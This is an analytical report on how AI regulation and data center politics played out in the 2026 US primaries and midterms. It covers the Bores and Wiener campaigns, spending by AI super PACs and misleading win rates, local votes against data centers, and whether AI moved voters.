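Voters who cared about AI rules could also choose Lasher. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers. When a *New Yorker* writer asked Bores to name a policy disagreement with Lasher, he could not. Together they won almost 74 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and Rogelberg noted that he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

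Both leading candidates supported AI safety, so the race is a bad test of whether voters reward that support. It is a somewhat better test of whether a candidate can win despite the AI industry's opposition. Bores nearly did, with $19 million of help and the support of large unions, including the city's teachers' union. His narrow loss might either encourage or discourage a state legislator considering an AI bill.

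### Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener had been fighting the AI industry for longer than Bores. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, was the first major attempt by a state to regulate advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad and likely to stifle innovation, although Anthropic had given tentative support to an amended version. In 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

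Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in California's 11th District. In California, candidates of all parties compete in one primary, and the top two advance to November. Many of Leading the Future's backers despised Wiener for his two bills, and Transformer predicted in January that the network would eventually announce its opposition to him. But there was no fight in the primary like the one over Bores in Manhattan. Three weeks after the primary, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Bores's race was the only one in the country where both sides of the AI dispute had fought each other.

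Wiener's opponents attacked him from the other direction. Saikat Chakrabarti, an early employee of the payments company Stripe and a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, suggested that Wiener would end up beholden to Big Tech. In February, Chakrabarti publicly asked why Anthropic had released its latest model, Opus 4.6, if it was so concerned about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought Chakrabarti was trying to get to Wiener's left, and that this might be the first time a candidate had made real questions of frontier AI governance a campaign issue. Another rival, the local politician Connie Chan, said she was all about "safety".

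These candidates evidently believed that being tough on AI companies was popular in San Francisco, and none of them ran on defending the industry. But Wiener had much more to run on than AI. He had passed more than 100 state laws on many subjects and was known as one of the country's more effective legislators. He was already the favourite on Polymarket in January, at 44 percent. He got through the June primary and won the seat in November.

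Wiener's victory shows that a well-known Democrat who wrote a frontier AI law can win in a very liberal city full of AI companies. It doesn't show that the law won him votes, and it provides little evidence about whether a candidate can survive an attack on the scale that Bores faced. Comparing the two results doesn't reveal the effect of the industry's money either, because the men differed too much in fame and experience, and so did their opponents. A fairer test would need a serious contender who opposed AI safety rules, preferably somewhere Republicans can win.

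### Should the AI safety movement back candidates?

People who worry about advanced AI had tried electoral politics before. In 2022, many supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many AI safety donors, backed Carrick Flynn for a House seat in Oregon, but he lost the primary. Transformer cited his defeat as a lesson that money doesn't guarantee a win, but said much had changed by the time Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns.

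Part of the case for trying again was that AI safety would have champions in office. Few members of Congress have written an AI safety law, and one who has can draft another, explain it to colleagues and notice when an amendment removes the important part. Bores also argued that he had shown he could pass a bill over the industry's opposition, since Hochul signed his after Trump's order threatening states that regulated AI. But he would have had only one of the 218 votes a bill needs in the House, and the industry had already managed to weaken his bill in Albany.

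Before the Manhattan vote, Public First's Brad Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If he was right, donors could mainly hope that their $19 million would elect a specialist, Bores, instead of a sympathetic colleague. A specialist would presumably spend more of his time on AI, which might be worth something, but donors could have put similar money into a race between a supporter of AI safety and an opponent.

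Carson's side had another reason to spend the money, which was to prove that politicians could survive the industry's threats. Kovacevich described the message as a promise of political support for anyone who leads the push for regulation. Transformer had warned in February that a defeat would make other Democrats more fearful. Afterwards, Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not "politically toxic", and pointed out that candidates who favoured AI safety had not gone quiet. Public First kept its promise to Bores, but at $19 million per candidate it can't support many others. Kovacevich doubted that there would be another battle like it soon.

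Some people in the movement worry that campaigning will make AI safety partisan. Bores and Wiener are both Democrats, and Bores's side spent months attacking "Trump's megadonors". That language is useful in Manhattan, but it may put off Republican senators whose votes are needed for a federal law. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already calling Anthropic left-wing and anti-Trump in October 2025.

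Public First's answer is to support both parties. Its first donations after Anthropic's gift in February went to two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat preemption in Congress, and Pete Ricketts, who favours export controls. Bores named the Republican senator Josh Hawley as a possible partner. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his primary for the Utah Senate. Since Republican voters also want AI rules, the danger seems to come more from how campaigns present the issue than from taking part in elections. But a movement that mainly funds candidates for safe Democratic seats will find it hard to look neutral.

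The objection about company money is harder to answer. Anthropic would have to obey the rules its allies want, but it also competes with OpenAI, so opponents can describe any candidate it helps as a pawn in a business dispute. Carson told Brown and colleagues that his organisation had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, and called the contest a fight between "two philosophical movements". Bores also said it was about ideology, not one company against another.

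Both replies may be true, but voters could not check them without a list of Public First's donors. The publicly named supporters included an Anthropic investor and an Anthropic employee, which was enough for Lasher and Schlossberg to make the accusation sound reasonable. Small donations from people with no stake in an AI company would be a better defence, although even Bores's individual donors were disproportionately wealthy people from other states.

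## What the November 2026 elections showed

In the general election on 3 November, the AI groups spent money on races far beyond Manhattan, and the results looked terrible for the industry. Leading the Future lost its biggest competitive race, and every candidate whom the populist AI PACs attacked lost. These losses are hard to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere that night, whether or not AI was an issue. Voters in dozens of towns and counties also voted against data centers, and those results are easier to interpret because the ballot questions weren't tied to a party.

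### Why win rates mislead

CNBC reported that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Bores. The two networks want different laws, so their records can't both be evidence that voters agreed with them about AI.

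A super PAC can get a high win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that the AI networks copied, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

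Sledge found that Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats before the general election. Its main risk was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records.

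Sources disagree about how many competitive races the network lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counted only South Carolina. Gage counted three, adding the losses of Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. Timing may explain part of the difference, since White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists the $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending.

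Of the $250 million in midterm spending that headlines attribute to "crypto and AI," $170 million came from crypto. Crypto money also funded the largest failure, a $64 million effort in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

### The landslide

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The day after the vote, Hashim called it the party's best result since Watergate by some measures. A result like that makes anyone who backed Democrats seem to have chosen well.

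Gage names 13 candidates whom the two large networks supported in notable November races. Sorting them by party and by network gives this:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for eight. Thirteen is a small number, and Gage's list isn't a random sample, but the gap is wide. In Florida's 25th District, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

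The populist AI PACs have the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so these were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If a vulnerable Republican had a 90 percent chance of losing that year, a group that picked nine and spent nothing would still see all nine lose about 39 percent of the time. The real chance may have been lower, but political groups also prefer targets who already look beatable.

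The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, so a Democratic landslide can't explain his defeat. He may simply have been a weak incumbent, though, since he had come close to losing in 2022, before there were any AI super PACs.

To measure the effect of the AI ads, researchers would need to compare the swing in the targeted districts with the swing in similar districts without them. Counts of wins and losses don't isolate that effect, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The same caution applies to the industry's defeats. If the wave explains why the populists' targets lost, it also explains why Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost, so their losses are weak evidence that AI money had become a liability with voters.

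### What Democrats said about AI

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, counted 136 races with ads on "tech accountability". Democratic ads ran in 125 of them and Republican ads in 28, with some races having both. The group's search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "AI". An ad about children's social media accounts could therefore count, while an ad that warned about AI without using any of the search terms might not. The total is a good measure of how common attacks on the technology industry had become, but not of how many candidates campaigned on AI safety.

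The ads were mainly about money. In Alaska, the Senate candidate Mary Peltola said data centers were pushing up people's bills. In Texas, James Talarico attacked his opponent for taking donations from the technology industry. The Democrats' House campaign committee encouraged this approach in its suggested messages, which it posts on public web pages so that outside groups can read them without breaking the rules against coordination. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that the committee's messages for almost half of the key battleground races mentioned AI and data centers. One attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers.

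Tech Oversight found that warnings about AI itself were less common. Hashim and colleagues found a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, and they treated it as a curiosity.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, came closest to campaigning on frontier AI in a competitive race. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He also tied the subject to jobs and living costs. His victory is decent evidence that a candidate can take a very strong position on AI and still win a swing state in a good year for Democrats, but not that the position helped him. Democrats who said less about superintelligence won in states much more Republican than Michigan.

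Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign in Ohio. He called Husted "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*) and told supporters on election night, "I do not work for data centers". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) includes that line and several like it from victory speeches. Ohio was a good place to try this, since 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. But Brown had lost by less than four points in 2024, and a much smaller swing than Democrats got in 2026 would have been enough to return him to the Senate.

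Gina Hinojosa's defeat of Governor Greg Abbott in Texas is even harder to attribute to AI, because Democrats also won the Senate race and many other state offices there. Abbott had become more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, as had Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who was re-elected. In the discussion Mills covered, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo took both shifts as signs of public resistance to data centers, though he had not seen either governor's polling. If he was right, Abbott lost despite moving towards voters on the issue.

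### Data centers and electricity bills

The argument that data centers raise electricity bills has two parts. A large data center can use as much power as a city, and when demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price rises for everybody on the same grid. Utilities also have to build lines and power plants to meet the new demand, and regulators often let them spread part of that cost across all their customers. In 2024 the price of reserving future power supply rose about ninefold at an auction run by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Ohio and all or part of eleven other states. PJM's independent market monitor later named data centers as the main reason for the high prices. Fuel costs, storms and ageing equipment also raise bills, but voters can't see their effect on the grid as easily as they can see a data center.

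Politicians had seen in November 2025 that electricity costs could win votes. Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the Public Service Commission, which approves electricity rates, and elected Democrats who had campaigned on rising bills. On the same day, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, the state with the most data centers, after arguing that they should pay their fair share for power. But Democrats did very well in general that day, so, as with the 2026 races, it is hard to tell how much the issue itself helped.

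Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, of which 40 went against development. Some early reports gave a less complete figure of just over 30. Among the 40, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for data centers and some other projects.

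Republican areas voted much like Democratic ones. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in the discussion Mills covered that "you don't see much of a difference" between the parties in the places that passed restrictions. These votes are the clearest evidence from November because a Republican who disliked data centers could vote to restrict them without helping a Democrat.

These results don't represent the country as a whole, however, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is planned or residents are already organising. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The results also don't show whether anybody would change their vote for Congress over the issue, since voters could oppose a data center directly and still vote for their usual party.

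This anger probably does not carry over to rules on AI models. Trapnell lists objections to water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also put electricity costs and local control among the main concerns. A law like the RAISE Act addresses none of these. A company could satisfy many of the objectors by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else, and then train any model it wanted.

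One reading of the elections is more hopeful for AI safety advocates. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* argued that voters in 2026 wanted candidates who would protect what they already had, including their jobs, homes and time. It quoted the journalist Astead Herndon, who thought people didn't want to feel like "guinea pigs in an experiment". Voters who feel that way might well support mandatory testing of frontier models, but a campaign would have to make the connection for them, and in 2026 most campaigns didn't go beyond electricity bills. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, since some places want the investment.

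Members of Congress who saw the ballot results could conclude that restraining AI companies is popular and vote for a frontier AI law, even if the people in those towns had no such law in mind.

### The populist right's bet

Some Republicans think their party could win on this issue. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and the broadcaster Steve Bannon all opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, and they present the technology companies as enemies of ordinary conservatives. They are betting that Republican voters will reward politicians who take on Big Tech, even when the White House sides with the companies.

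Doug Fiefia's primary win in Utah is the best result for those who argue that AI safety wins votes. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill, and according to Axios he publicly defied it for months before Republican voters nominated him for the state Senate. A Republican primary is a good test of the argument because party loyalty can't decide the result. But this was one state legislative race, and its small electorate also knew Fiefia for other reasons. The result suggests that a Republican can survive defying Trump on AI, but it doesn't prove that defiance wins votes.

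Republicans on the safety side did badly in the general election. Public First backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, and all four lost. Public First had spent $960,000 on Marques in the primary, and his district had been redrawn to favour his party. These losses don't refute the populists, since Republicans of every kind were losing. The two large networks' ads also mostly avoided AI, as Curi noted, so many voters would not have known that these candidates differed from other Republicans on it.

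Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, the one who won, is an awkward example. The safety network endorsed him, but Public First's $263,000 went to his primary. In the general election, the crypto industry's Fairshake helped him by spending $13.5 million against his independent opponent, and one ad attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

Other Republicans did try the message. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's AI accord into law before 2028.

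The local data center votes suggest that these Republicans have an audience. Their potential gain in a general election is less clear, because most of that audience already votes Republican. The strategy makes more sense in primaries, or as a way of denying Democrats an advantage with swing voters. It also has opponents inside the party. Semafor pointed out that technology stocks had surged since Trump took office, which benefits Republicans with retirement funds.

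### Did AI decide votes?

Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that he and his colleagues had looked at before the election, people could name any issue as the most important for their vote, and less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers. In the battleground version, the figure was still below 1 percent, though AI ranked ahead of crime, guns and racism. Hashim and his colleagues thought AI played "a small but meaningful role" by feeding into worries about corruption, jobs and bills.

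Politico's coverage, as Gage cites it, was more favorable to the safety side. It reported the populist groups' perfect record and the exit poll's 56 percent, which Gage describes as a result about "AI and data centers", though Reason and CBS News describe a question about AI data centers only. Brad Carson of Public First told Politico, "We showed our might." Before the vote he had argued more cautiously that politics means "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". Hashim and colleagues compared such voters to those who care most about guns or abortion. That could turn out to be right, but single-issue voters help a campaign most when they are willing to leave their usual party, and a landslide makes it hard to tell who would have done so over AI.

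Industry-backed groups said before the election that people didn't hate AI enough for it to shift votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for other people's wins. The polls and the landslide mostly support these claims. But if AI doesn't shift votes, a politician has little to fear from supporting AI rules except the industry's money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future disagreed, telling Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it was committed for several election cycles.
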